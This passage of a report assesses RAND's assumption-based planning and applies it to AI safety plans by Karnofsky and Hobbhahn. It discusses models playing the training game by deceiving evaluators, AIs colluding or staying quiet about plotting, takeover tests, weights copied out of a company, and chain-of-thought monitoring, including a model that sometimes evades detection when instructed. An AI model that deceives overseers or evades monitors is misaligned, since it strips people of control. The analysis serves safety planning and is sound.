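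Shell had also hedged against the scenario simply because it was plausible. It made an extra effort to cut the cost of the platform, avoided overinvesting in new oil fields and, unlike its rivals, did not buy other oil companies at premium prices. When oil prices fell, Shell was able to buy reserves at half the price of six months before.

The details don't quite fit a single chain from scenario to signpost to profit. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that the 35 per cent limit now looked likely to fall, so the hedges had paid off for some reason other than a flood of Soviet gas. Shell's planners had separately considered that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, might lose its unity. A hedge can pay off because of a different failure from the one that inspired it, which makes it harder to say how much credit the analysis deserves. Schwartz also gives no specifics of what Shell did after its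 signpost appeared, so Dewar and colleagues presume that it followed its plan.

Anecdotes like these show that an outsider can find an assumption that a head of planning has missed, and that planners can sometimes define a political signpost specific enough to name a person. They can't show how often either happens, because people seldom tell stories about expensive hedges that were never needed. Dewar estimates from his own applications of the method that a typical one uncovers at least one or two dangerous implicit assumptions. His estimate doesn't measure how many failures the method prevented, which is what an organisation cares about.

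### A test on a contentious subject

RAND later tried the method on counterterrorism strategy, which divides people far more than the Army's choice of doctrine. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, a briefing published in January 2008, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues asked whether assumption-based planning could help contentious groups debate rival strategies more systematically, and held two sets of workshops to try it out. They had noticed that expert decision-makers and citizens often struggle to assess such strategies, partly because terrorism arouses strong emotions and much about it is deeply uncertain.

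The 1993 report had already given some reason to expect the method to help. It argued that an organisation's politics can be thought of as a view about which assumptions matter. If planners first list the assumptions without regard to politics, they can more easily see where politics enters, and sceptics get a legitimate way to make their case. As an example of how valuable sceptics can be, the report cites the 1920s, when the Army bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare and only the political skill of some officers kept the work going.

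The workshops addressed the quality of a debate, which is easier to observe than the quality of a strategy. Two opponents who discover that they disagree about a single assumption have made progress, even if both their strategies are bad. Lempert and colleagues describe the workshops as an attempt and do not claim in their summary that the debates improved. They do report that assumption-based planning became the foundation for a family of quantitative methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. This is evidence that the idea influenced other researchers, but not that the original, qualitative version leads to better decisions.

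### Staffs that did not replan

Military command staffs offer a more direct test, because an experimenter can ask them to make a plan and then break its assumptions. Rydmark's *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control* describes two such studies. In Brehmer and Thunholm's 2011 study, staffs received information indicating that the assumptions behind their plans were no longer valid, but they didn't replan in time. Riese and colleagues had obtained similar results in 2008.

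This finding raises doubts about any method that relies on signposts, because the staffs had, in effect, been shown the signpost. Rydmark, a researcher at the Swedish Defence University, suggests that they may have lacked an adequate technique for assessing assumptions and so missed that theirs had failed. If so, writing down the crucial assumptions and their warning signs in advance should help. But the staffs may also have understood the information and been reluctant to abandon a plan they had worked hard on, or they may have started to replan too late. A better list of signposts wouldn't fix either problem. An organisation would need to agree beforehand what it will do when a signpost appears and who has the authority to start.

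Rydmark takes Brehmer and Thunholm's results to indicate that staffs can replan in time if they use techniques for identifying crucial assumptions and the early signs of their failure. These techniques are close to RAND's first and third steps, and the results are the closest thing to experimental support for those steps. But Rydmark calls the results limited and uncertain, and asks for more systematic and controlled studies. When Rydmark wrote, the Swedish armed forces had no systematically tested technique for assessing assumptions, and nobody knew whether their existing procedure caught all the important ones. NATO's planning directive told staffs to evaluate the risk of each assumption but, apart from a template, gave no clear guidance on how to do it.

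RAND's form of assumption-based planning would not fill this gap. Rydmark wants a technique that works under time pressure, without statistics on how often similar events have happened, without outside experts, and before the plan is complete. RAND's method can work without the statistics because it relies on judgement, but it starts from a finished plan, benefits from outsiders, and can require days of work on imagined futures. The staff studies therefore support the idea that people handle broken assumptions badly, but give less support to RAND's remedy.

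### Similar techniques in intelligence work

American intelligence agencies use a related set of step-by-step procedures, called structured analytic techniques, that are meant to expose an analyst's reasoning. In one, the key-assumptions check, analysts list what their judgement rests on and ask whether each item holds, which is similar to RAND's search for vulnerable assumptions. In another, the premortem, people imagine that a plan or judgement has failed and explain why. RAND looks for hedges in a similar way, by treating a possible failure as certain.

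The main finding of *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND pilot study, was that U.S. intelligence agencies greatly expanded their use of structured analytic techniques after the intelligence failures over weapons of mass destruction, but did almost no systematic evaluation of whether the techniques improved analysis. The researchers reviewed 63 finished products from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Only a minority explicitly used the techniques, but those addressed a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest.

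A broader range does not mean a more accurate answer, but breadth is the more relevant measure for assumption-based planning, because planners use its second step to identify what could happen, not to predict what will. The greater problem is that nobody assigned the techniques at random. Careful analysts may be more likely to use them, and analysts may also use them more often when a question is unusually open, so the analyst or the question could explain the breadth. The pilot study also covers these techniques as a group, so it does not isolate the effect of checking assumptions. RAND proposed controlled experiments, reviews and interviews to settle these questions.

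### Is it more than critical thinking?

Dewar writes that good planners routinely confront uncertainty, and that assumption-based planning adds a double-check on what they have overlooked, forgotten or buried. He therefore partly agrees with a sceptic who might say that his method, scenario planning and similar tools all amount to telling people to think critically.

The tools do at least direct critical thinking at different things. Scenario planners usually begin with the outside world, pick the most important uncertainties, and describe several futures. Dewar observes that organisations often hire consultants to write these descriptions, and that the results can be well researched but hard to relate to the organisation's decisions. In assumption-based planning, planners begin with the plan and build a future around each assumption that could fail, so every future has some bearing on the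 plan.

Some of the method's rules also lead to answers that a thoughtful person might not reach alone. For example, RAND's definition of a load-bearing assumption excluded fighting alongside allies, and the warning-time test can rank a distant danger above a near one. Other people can apply the same rules to the same plan and see where their answers differ, which is harder when they are only told to think hard.

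So the method is distinct from critical thinking, but it may be no better. To answer the sceptic, a study would need to compare a group using the method with an equally able group that spends the same number of hours criticising the plan in any way it likes. None of the evidence above includes that comparison.

### What its developers concede

In 1995 Dewar spoke at a US Air Force symposium on planning methods, where he was the only presenter to discuss his method's weaknesses as well as its strengths. He thinks developers abdicate their responsibility when they leave it to others to discuss a method's weaknesses, because nobody knows them better than its developers.

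He concedes that assumption-based planning adds little in a fairly stable world, where less is uncertain, so planners make fewer assumptions and miss fewer dangerous ones. He also accepts that futures built from broken assumptions will not form a complete set, although starting with the most load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions gives planners more confidence that they have included the main futures.

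Dewar and colleagues add that planners can never know when they have found every important assumption. They recommend repeating the process and keeping each assumption on the list from one planning cycle to the next unless events make it obsolete, so that the list grows more complete over time. They also concede that the method can't replace creative thinking or critical judgement, and that the result will be only as good as the planners' insight and care. This makes the method harder to evaluate, because a poor result can always be blamed on the planners.

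The most serious technical limitation concerns assumptions that fail together. If a plan has *M* pairs, each consisting of an assumption and one way it could fail, there are 2<sup>*M*</sup> − 1 possible combinations of failures. That is 15 combinations for the four pairs that RAND carried forward in its Army 21 work, and 1,023 for ten pairs. Nobody can write and study that many imagined futures, so RAND advises imagining one failure at a time, which reduces the number to *M*.

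Studying assumptions one at a time is practical, but it works best when they fail independently, and RAND's example suggests that they often don't. The report notes that signs of a Soviet break-up in 1985 would have weakened assumptions about nuclear deterrence, the location of bases, the policy of containment and the future of NATO, all at once. If an organisation had prepared for each failure separately, its hedges might compete for the same money, or the hedge for one assumption might rely on another that had just failed. A planner can reduce the problem by first asking which assumptions could fail for the same reason, though this step is an addition to RAND's procedure.

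### Use on AI plans

Nobody appears to have published an application of assumption-based planning to AI policy or to an AI developer's safety plan. Some evaluators give developers marks for stating their assumptions, as described earlier, but stating assumptions involves much less than working out how each one could fail and what to do about it. Anyone who applies RAND's steps to an AI plan is therefore doing original analysis and has no record of success in the field to cite.

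The Army's timetable is also hard to apply to AI safety plans. The Army's "near-term" actions affected plans no closer than two years out, because the budget for the next two years was already fixed. For somebody who expects AGI in two or three years, that delay would use up most or all of the time available. RAND's habit of leaving leftover assumptions for the next planning cycle is also riskier when only two or three annual cycles remain than when the horizon is 30 years away. A company can probably move staff and computing power faster than an army can move its budget, but training people or negotiating with a government may take as long as ever.

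The method can be judged sooner when plans have short horizons. The Army's planners would have had to wait decades to see which of their assumptions failed. People have been writing AI plans for short timelines since at least 2022, and some of the assumptions in them can already be checked against what happened. These checks can show whether a careful reader could have found the failed assumptions in the plan at the time, and whether there would have been enough warning to act. They can't prove that assumption-based planning would have led to better decisions, because there is no parallel plan to compare.

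## Holden Karnofsky's 2022 plan for a company about to build transformative AI

In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines an AI company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special safety measures before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky asks what the company should do with that time.

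Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, borrowed Magma from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, she had used the company to argue that ordinary training methods would probably end with AI systems seizing power from people unless developers took special precautions. In her scenario, Magma trains a single model by what she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks". The company gives the model many kinds of hard task, such as writing software, playing games and forecasting, and rewards whatever its evaluators judge to be good work.

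Evaluators make systematic mistakes. A model that understands people well enough will sometimes earn a higher reward by deceiving them than by being honest, so training pushes it to look safe and to cheat when it won't be caught. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". If Magma catches the model cheating and punishes it, the model may learn to wait to cheat until nobody can stop it. Karnofsky takes this problem as given and asks what a careful company could do about it.

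### What Magma should do

If Magma deploys its system, the system may have goals that nobody intended and take control from people, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful company may deploy a dangerous system instead, which he calls inaction risk. He therefore wants Magma to build AI safe enough to help reduce inaction risk. Such AI could patch security holes before a hostile system exploits them, speed up research on alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend), or help governments check on one another's AI projects.

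Ideally, the AI would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing. Nobody knows how to train for that, so Karnofsky adds honesty, corrigibility (letting people alter the system or shut it down) and legibility, which may be easier. He explains legibility with a request for a solar panel that is more than twice as cost-efficient as today's. One AI might hand over unreadable software and a list of factory instructions, with the assurance that its instructions have always worked before. Karnofsky wants Magma to aim instead for an AI that explains the engineering so well that a human team could build the panel without the AI's help.

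Most of the plan is about how to get these properties and check for them. Magma needs to reward its models accurately, which means catching bad behaviour that would fool a casual evaluator. It can break work into pieces small enough to judge, have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, or put a lot of effort into each reward. It should also search for unusual inputs that cause a model to misbehave, and train the misbehaviour away. In one of Karnofsky's examples, Magma does this for the worst 1 per cent of cases, then for the worst 1 per cent of those, and so on for five rounds. In a sense, this deals with behaviour that would occur once in ten billion cases (0.01<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>−10</sup>). He doesn't conclude that the risk after deployment is that small, because a deployed model will have opportunities it never had in training.

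Magma should also keep testing whether these measures work. It can spend 100 times the usual effort examining output that has passed its normal checks, and it can give a model a reason to reveal bad intentions. Karnofsky suggests that Magma spend $10 million running a virtual environment that the model is able to take over, and promise to shut everything down afterwards whatever the model does. Because Magma won't punish a takeover, a model that wants control has little reason to hold back, and its attempt would warn Magma. If a test finds a problem, he thinks Magma should look for fundamental improvements to its methods and warn others, instead of penalising the behaviour and carrying on.

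Karnofsky puts "AI checks and balances" at the centre of the plan. Magma would train models with different abilities and incentives, and have them inspect one another. This might fail if people can't tell which of two arguing AIs is lying, or if the AIs collude. For example, a model that notices others plotting might stay quiet because it expects them to reward it once they are in charge.

A companion post, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, covers what Magma should do outside the company. It adds a second fictional organisation, IAIA, which tracks AI projects around the world and tries to stop dangerous ones. Magma and IAIA first work on safety, security and deals with other companies, and later deploy safe systems to protect against unsafe ones. If these measures look likely to fail, the two organisations may urge governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including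 the threat of military force.

Karnofsky does not promise that the plan would succeed. He has little sympathy for estimates that put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10 or above 90 per cent.

### Stipulating an assumption and believing it

Cotra is unusually clear about which of her assumptions she believes. She assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce transformative AI, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She considers the assumption about human feedback plausible enough to examine closely. She says she makes the other two to show what would happen if nobody tried hard to prevent a takeover, not because she believes them. She also didn't expect transformative AI to arrive as soon as it does in her story, though she gave it more than a 5 per cent chance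 of arriving within ten years.

A stipulated assumption is one that a planner supposes is true in order to see what follows. RAND would call it an elected assumption, and it belongs on a planner's list whether or not anyone believes it. Karnofsky stipulated Magma's lead without predicting it, so he would not have been wrong if it turned out to be two weeks, but a real company that had copied his plan would be in serious trouble. Unless the assumption is true, the company's managers need a hedge.

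Karnofsky did not use assumption-based planning, so its application to his plan here is original. He states most of his assumptions, including the training method, the lead over rivals and the knowledge that transformative AI is near. He also relies on an unstated assumption that other developers and governments would slow down if Magma, the company in his plan, showed them evidence of danger. Several of his recommendations depend on this, since he wants Magma to use its findings to argue for slowing AI development "across the board", to warn others when an audit fails, and to use its AI systems' warnings to buy time. He also prepares for rivals who don't slow down. Magma would use its safe AI systems to defend against dangerous ones and to help governments enforce rules, and the companion post adds drastic measures. But these defences require safe and powerful AI, so persuasion matters most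 before Magma has any. Anthropic's retreat in 2026 from its pledge to pause makes the assumption harder to take for granted.

Magma's lead over its rivals is a load-bearing assumption, because the plan would change if Magma had no lead or a much longer one. With no lead, Magma would not have time for lengthy audits, and the plan would shrink to quick measures and deals with rivals. With a ten-year lead, inaction risk would be much less pressing, and Magma would lose its main reason for deploying anything dangerous. Karnofsky writes that he would give several developers largely the same advice, so the assumption that Magma is the only developer in the story is not load-bearing.

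The assumption that models tend to play the training game is also load-bearing, but its failure would be good news. Magma could then correct bad behaviour as it appeared, and most of the expensive measures would be unnecessary. Participants in the Army's workshop similarly found that they preferred the world in which the Army lost its global role. But Karnofsky thinks it is very hard to know whether models naturally play the training game, so Magma might never get a clear signpost that it could relax.

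The table covers six assumptions that seem both load-bearing and vulnerable. Some of the actions come from Karnofsky's posts, and the rest are suggestions.

| Assumption | Stated? | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement supplies most of the reward in training | Yes, loosely | Developers find many tasks that a program can mark | Leading models improve mainly through such tasks | Keep human review in the training of important skills | Try each safety measure on models trained in other ways |
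| Magma leads its rivals by 6 to 24 months | Yes | A rival catches up or steals the model | The gap between comparable releases shrinks | Improve security and make deals with rivals | Finish the slowest safety work early |
| Magma can tell that transformative AI is about a year away | Yes | Abilities jump suddenly | Internal forecasts keep turning out too low | Test models more often during training | Begin special measures before they seem necessary |
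| Magma faces one main decision about deployment | By Cotra, as a simplification | The company releases a long series of slightly better models | Models already do much of the company's research | Set limits in advance that apply to every release | Spread audits across all releases |
| Evidence of danger will persuade others to slow down | No | Rivals dispute the evidence or see a chance to overtake | Rivals ignore smaller warnings | Agree beforehand on what evidence would count | Develop safety measures that work without a pause |
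| AI can do useful safety research before it is too dangerous to use | Partly | Models become good at hacking sooner than at research | Scores rise much faster on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones | Find better ways to judge safety research | Keep human-led research going |

The warning-time test shows that some of this work has to begin before the scenario does. Karnofsky notes that writing a secure operating system could take much longer than patching individual holes. If it took three years, Magma, which has less than two, would have to begin more than a year before it had good reason to think transformative AI was near. Work on an agreement about what evidence would justify a pause may also have to begin early, since rivals have to negotiate it.

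### From human ratings to automatic checks

In 2022, developers commonly used human ratings to shape a language model's behaviour. They first trained the model to predict text, mostly from the internet. People then compared or rated its answers. Because people could not rate every answer, developers trained a second model to predict the ratings. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) to push the first model towards answers that the second model scored highly.

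Developers later added large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, usually with a long chain of thought, and a program marks each one. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. OpenAI released an early model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1, by comparing maths answers with the correct ones and running code against tests. DeepSeek still used a model of human preferences for more general requests.

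Whether this change broke Karnofsky's assumption depends on how broadly he meant it. The assumption partly failed if he meant the method as simplified accounts describe it, with people giving a model a thumbs up or a thumbs down. But Cotra defines the method as learning from human feedback "and other metrics of performance", and her examples of what Magma might reward include winning games and proving theorems. Karnofsky likewise writes that the "supervisor" handing out rewards may mix human judgement with automated scoring, and on that broader reading the assumption held.

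A planner should therefore write down which version the plan needs. A signpost for the narrow version would have appeared by early 2025, whereas few changes in training could have made the broad version false. Much of the plan depends only on the broad version, but some of its remedies depend on people doing most of the judging.

The worry about rewarding the wrong behaviour applies almost unchanged to automatically checked tasks. Karnofsky's example is a model whose code secretly corrupts the development environment so that the code seems to perform better than it does. That trick would fool an automatic test at least as easily as a person. Because a program checks the work, these tasks probably teach a model less about manipulating people, but they may teach it more about finding gaps in tests.

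Karnofsky also stresses that even perfectly accurate rewards would not determine how a model behaves outside training. A model could answer every maths problem correctly and still misbehave the first time it had a real opportunity to seize control. His advice to search for situations that might tempt the model to misbehave, audit the model and tighten security therefore applies regardless of where the rewards come from.

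Karnofsky's remedies for inaccurate rewards have fared less well. He thought putting great effort into each reward would be most feasible if models could learn from very few rewards, but large-scale reinforcement learning uses an enormous number. Debates and smaller subtasks help human judges, so they add little when a program can grade the answer. They still matter for work that no program can grade, which includes much of alignment research.

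Developers have moved furthest from what Karnofsky calls process-based training, in which a company rewards a model for producing a plan that makes sense to people, and rarely or never for how the plan turns out. He liked this approach because the model would gain nothing by secretly interfering with the outcome. When a program checks only the final answer, the developer rewards the outcome whether or not anyone could follow the work, which favours the AI in the solar-panel example that hands over instructions nobody understands. A company that returned to process-based training might lose some of the ability its models gained from being rewarded for results.

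Karnofsky warns that if Magma learns to read a model's internal state well enough to recognise dishonesty, rewarding states that look honest may teach the model to hide its dishonesty. Magma could instead use the technique only for testing, so that the model gets no training in how to defeat it. This warning has become more widely relevant because the same choice arises with the chain of thought, on which Hobbhahn's 2025 plan relies heavily.

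Automatic checks may also change which abilities models gain first. It is usually easy to check whether a model has broken into a computer, but much harder to check whether its idea for making AI safer is any good. If models improve fastest at tasks that programs can grade, Magma could have a model that is very good at hacking but mediocre at safety research. This would be a problem for Karnofsky's plan even if every reward were accurate, because he wants Magma's AI to do much of the work of aligning its successors.

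### Karnofsky's defence of nearcasting

Karnofsky's main argument for stipulating so much is that planning without these assumptions is very hard. If transformative AI could arrive at any time over several decades, an action that helps under one theory of the future may do harm under another. Assuming that it arrives soon, by familiar methods, removes much of that uncertainty. He compares this to estimating who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the result of the real one. Planners can then adjust their answer for how the future is likely to differ from the assumed scenario.

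Karnofsky's assumptions are most likely to hold if transformative AI comes soon, because training methods and politics will have had little time to change. Early planning is also most valuable in that case, because few people will have prepared and they will have little time to think once events begin. A planner who thinks an early arrival is improbable can still reasonably spend effort preparing for it.

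Finally, repeating the exercise every few years lets planners see how their conclusions change. Karnofsky admits this isn't a good way to learn from experience, but better ones are scarce in this field. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight.

Karnofsky's argument about timing has held up well. OpenAI released o1 just over two years after his post, and Magma had less than two years, so if transformative AI had arrived on the schedule he stipulated, developers would probably have built it in roughly the way he supposed. It has not arrived, but this doesn't count against him, since he never predicted that it would. However, someone who follows the 2022 plan in 2026 is still assuming the training methods of 2022, and can no longer argue that there has been too little time for them to change.

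There has also been some of the progress that Karnofsky hoped would come from repeating the exercise. Hobbhahn asked a similar question in 2025 and made the chain of thought more prominent than it is in Karnofsky's plan. This is only weak evidence that the exercise works, because two people might have answered differently even in the same year.

The sharp division between developing a model in the laboratory and using it in the outside world looks less realistic. Cotra had Magma train its model from scratch in one giant run and deploy it only afterwards, but said she actually expected companies to improve their models continuously over many years of use. Companies have since released one model after another, each somewhat more capable. Cotra argues that more realistic details would not change her main conclusions about the risk, and that may be right, but they do change the timetable for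 safety work. Magma can concentrate its effort on one major decision, whereas a real company has to decide at each release whether this is the model that deserves an audit at 100 times the usual effort.

Stipulating an assumption may also lead people to stop trying to change the conditions they have stipulated, which this defence doesn't address. An alignment researcher who gave a talk based on Karnofsky's scenario later regretted its relaxed tone. He thought that if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years by following the kind of plan he had described, there would be roughly a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. He called this totally unacceptable, and explained that he had seen his job as making the best of whatever situation developers were in, and preventing such a dire situation as somebody else's. He had since become more hopeful about persuading companies to slow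 down, for example by automating research over a decade instead of a year. In RAND's terms, he had treated the political environment as fixed and so had overlooked the shaping actions.

### Would developers do better to cooperate?

In a long reply to Karnofsky, two authors propose that Magma should sometimes let a rival's AI go first. Leading developers would agree in advance to deploy whichever developer's system turned out to be best aligned. They argue that alignment depends partly on luck, so the company that works hardest on safety may not get the safest system.

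In one example, the more careful of two companies has a 10 per cent chance of building a system so well aligned that people could trust it with the future, and its rival has a 4 per cent chance. A perfect test of the careful company's system would have a 90 per cent chance of showing that it fell short of this standard, in which case the rival's 4 per cent chance would be the better bet. Real tests are less conclusive, but the argument still works if they lower the careful company's estimate of its own chance to below 4 per cent more than half the time.

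This arithmetic assumes that what the careful company has learned doesn't change the rival's chance. If both companies train their models in the same way, the careful company's failure is evidence against the rival's system too, so 4 per cent is too high. The careful company would also have to trust its rival's tests, and its leaders would have to give up the prestige of deploying first. The reply predicts that this prestige will be hard to give up, and suggests raising the prestige of holding a dangerous model back.

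In the companion post, Karnofsky recommends deals with other companies, from sharing information to full mergers, and suggests that rivals could hold shares in Magma to benefit from its success. The reply presents its proposal as an extension of his framework and suggests that he would probably accept it. Still, Karnofsky's Magma mostly tries to stay ahead of less careful companies, whereas the reply's version might let one of them go ahead. How much this difference matters depends on why companies race. A reader who commented on the companion post doubted that the leading companies had thought much about what they would do with great power, or that each believed it would use that power better than the others. The reader suspected that their reasons for racing were mainly psychological. If so, fairly small incentives might be enough to change their behaviour.

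The reply also disputes some of the technical advice. Karnofsky claims that even a small increase in the chance of being caught could make deception much less worthwhile for an AI. The reply argues that supervisors must also be able to tell easily caught deceptions from hard-to-catch ones, and must very rarely punish honest behaviour by mistake. The threat of punishment may also fail to deter a model that doesn't care about reward. The reply is also more pessimistic than Karnofsky about debates between AIs, because it sees little reason to think they reliably favour the truth.

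One author gives Magma a 25 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gives it 56 per cent. Both expect extra effort to help only a little. One estimates that doubling the work on reducing risk would lower the risk by about 3 per cent in relative terms, and the other estimates 0.4 per cent. Karnofsky is more hopeful, since he thinks taking the risk more seriously is likely to reduce it. If extra effort helps as little as they estimate, Magma would gain less from doing more of what he recommends than from changing the conditions he stipulates, such as how much time it has and how its rivals behave.

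## Marius Hobbhahn's 2025 plan for AGI by 2027

Karnofsky gave his fictional company between six months and two years for special safety measures. Hobbhahn allows much less time in *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025. He imagines an AI company telling him that it fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out his plan, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He wants to give that company the best possible answer.

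Hobbhahn calls the post "low-effort" and says it has almost no theoretical grounding. He hoped the companies already had much better plans, and suggested a prize for the best public one. A gap in the post is therefore less damning than the same gap in a company's official policy.

### The timeline and the two minimum goals

In Hobbhahn's median timeline, AI systems in 2025 can reliably do machine-learning engineering tasks that take people two to four hours. By 2026 they can do eight-hour tasks, and in 2027 an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company. A year later, AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He thought the first AI able to replace a top researcher could also arrive sooner, by the end of 2025 or in 2026.

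He bases this on the pace of progress since 2019, the companies' own forecasts, and his belief that no fundamental obstacle remains. The companies have some reason to exaggerate, but he notes that several people who left them still expect AGI soon. The case for having a plan doesn't depend on his median being right. He argues only that the timeline is plausible, for example more than 10 per cent likely, and that a company should prepare for something that likely.

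The company has to achieve at least two things. First, it must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, Hobbhahn wants security to reach at least SL4, the second highest of five levels in a RAND report on protecting weights. If a spy steals the weights, or the model copies itself out of the company, nobody can ensure that the company's other safety measures apply to the copy.

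Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The company would use this AI for safety research, and Hobbhahn imagines it doing 100 years of human work in less than one. The results would help make the next system safe. His plan only has to get the company to an AI it can trust with this research, but everything afterwards depends on that trust.

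He sorts the measures into two layers. Layer 1 contains readable reasoning, detailed monitoring, a fallback if the reasoning can't be read, a better understanding of scheming, tests of whether all of this works, and security. Layer 2 contains better alignment training, basic research, openness about the company's safety reasoning, and a kind of safety-first culture that he thinks may exist only in militaries. He compares the plan to asking for brakes on a car before anybody has thought about airbags.

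Hobbhahn wrote that a plan missing any one part of layer 1 would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader objected that this was too strong, because monitoring readable and accurate reasoning would very likely be enough to stop the first research-accelerating AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn agreed to rephrase the claim. He thinks leaving out a measure would push the risk above the level humanity should accept, and that level is far below certain catastrophe. The measures are still load-bearing under this weaker claim, because a company that lost one would have to change its plan to bring the risk back down.

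### How conservative are the assumptions?

Hobbhahn describes his assumptions as conservative. He assumes no major breakthrough in alignment, so the company works with improved versions of its existing tools. He also assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing. Governments may make some voluntary commitments compulsory and require outside audits, but there is no major treaty and no big new law in the United States or Britain. AGI comes from a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained with a lot of reinforcement learning and without any change to the core architecture.

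The first three assumptions are conservative in the ordinary sense. If one of them fails because of a breakthrough, a pause or a good law, the company is better off than it planned for. But if the assumption about architecture fails, the new design could remove the readable reasoning on which the plan's preferred defence depends. Hobbhahn partly allows for this, writing that even modest additions such as better memory might make the chain of thought unreadable or inaccurate. Still, a planner who treated all four assumptions as conservative might overlook the one whose failure could weaken the plan.

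### Readable reasoning in RAND's five steps

Hobbhahn's plan covers several steps of assumption-based planning for the chain of thought, though he did not use the method. The arrangement of the steps below, and the content of any he left out, are this report's own analysis.

The assumption is that models will keep reasoning in a chain of thought that is *legible* (people can read it) and *faithful* (it reflects the real reasons for what the model does). Hobbhahn would make monitoring the company's main defence if both hold, but secondary to the fallback if either fails. The assumption is therefore load-bearing, and it is unusually explicit because he states beforehand how the plan would change without it.

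The assumption is also vulnerable, and it can fail in at least three ways:

- The model reasons in a language that people can't read.
- The model writes readable reasoning that leaves out or misstates its real reasons.
- The model becomes able to do difficult work while writing little or nothing.

Reinforcement learning could cause these failures by pushing a model towards a private shorthand or rewarding it for reasoning that looks good. They could also occur if developers adopt an architecture in which models reason in internal numbers instead of words, as Meta's experimental COCONUT does. One reader of Hobbhahn's post predicted that such models would perform much better in the long run, though perhaps not by 2027.

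Hobbhahn's signpost for the private language is evidence that the heavy reinforcement learning behind models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 makes their reasoning illegible. He wants any developer that finds such evidence to share it as soon as possible, and then to put significant effort into decoding the language. He names no signpost for the other two failures, but he asks for hundreds of tests of whether a model's reasoning is faithful, and those could provide one.

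His shaping actions are to research what keeps reasoning readable, to give low priority to designs like COCONUT, and to pay more for models whose reasoning is easier to understand. He suggests that developers should be willing to pay twice as much to run such a model in normal use, and up to five times as much when the stakes are high. His hedge is to develop safeguards that do not rely on readable reasoning, even if the reasoning stays readable.

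### What the tests found

A weak version of Hobbhahn's signpost appeared within months. In the online discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a reader pointed out that an OpenAI model seemed to have learned to save space by dropping common words such as "the" and "is". Its reasoning was still mostly coherent but a bit difficult to read. This was not really a private language, and one example was too little to tell whether it was the start of one.

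Better measurements followed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model has done. A model carries out a task, and a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about it. In some tests, for example, the researchers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint influenced the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, scores the monitor by multiplying two rates:

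score = (share of real cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that raises the alarm every time scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases. In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI later released test data and code so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added scores for its older models, going back to o1.

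In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported on a different quality, controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning when told to. For example, researchers might ask a model to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either, so a low score is reassuring. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time on long chains of thought, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks cut controllability more than tenfold. The Decoder gives the highest score among the 13 or so models in the study as 36.1 per cent, but Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as 15.4 per cent.

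Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's tests also showed that Astra can sometimes avoid detection when instructed to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives controllability scores for chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words):

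| Model | Share of chains of thought it controlled as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found. OpenAI was still investigating why. A company that had assumed the March result applied to all models would have expected more training to make its models safer to monitor.

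Monitorability fell mostly because Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning. When it writes at greater length, most, but not all, of the gap closes. In one set of health questions, a change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning appeared unrelated to the change. This is a failure of faithfulness, because the reasoning was readable but left out something that had affected the answer.

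Astra also needs written reasoning less. The newsletter Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times as long as the problems GPT-5.6 Sol could solve that way. When a reader of Hobbhahn's post asked how anybody could know that a model's stated reasons were its real ones, researchers suggested comparing its performance with and without written reasoning. If a model does much better with written reasoning, it probably uses the writing to reach its answers. That evidence for faithfulness gets weaker as models improve without written reasoning.

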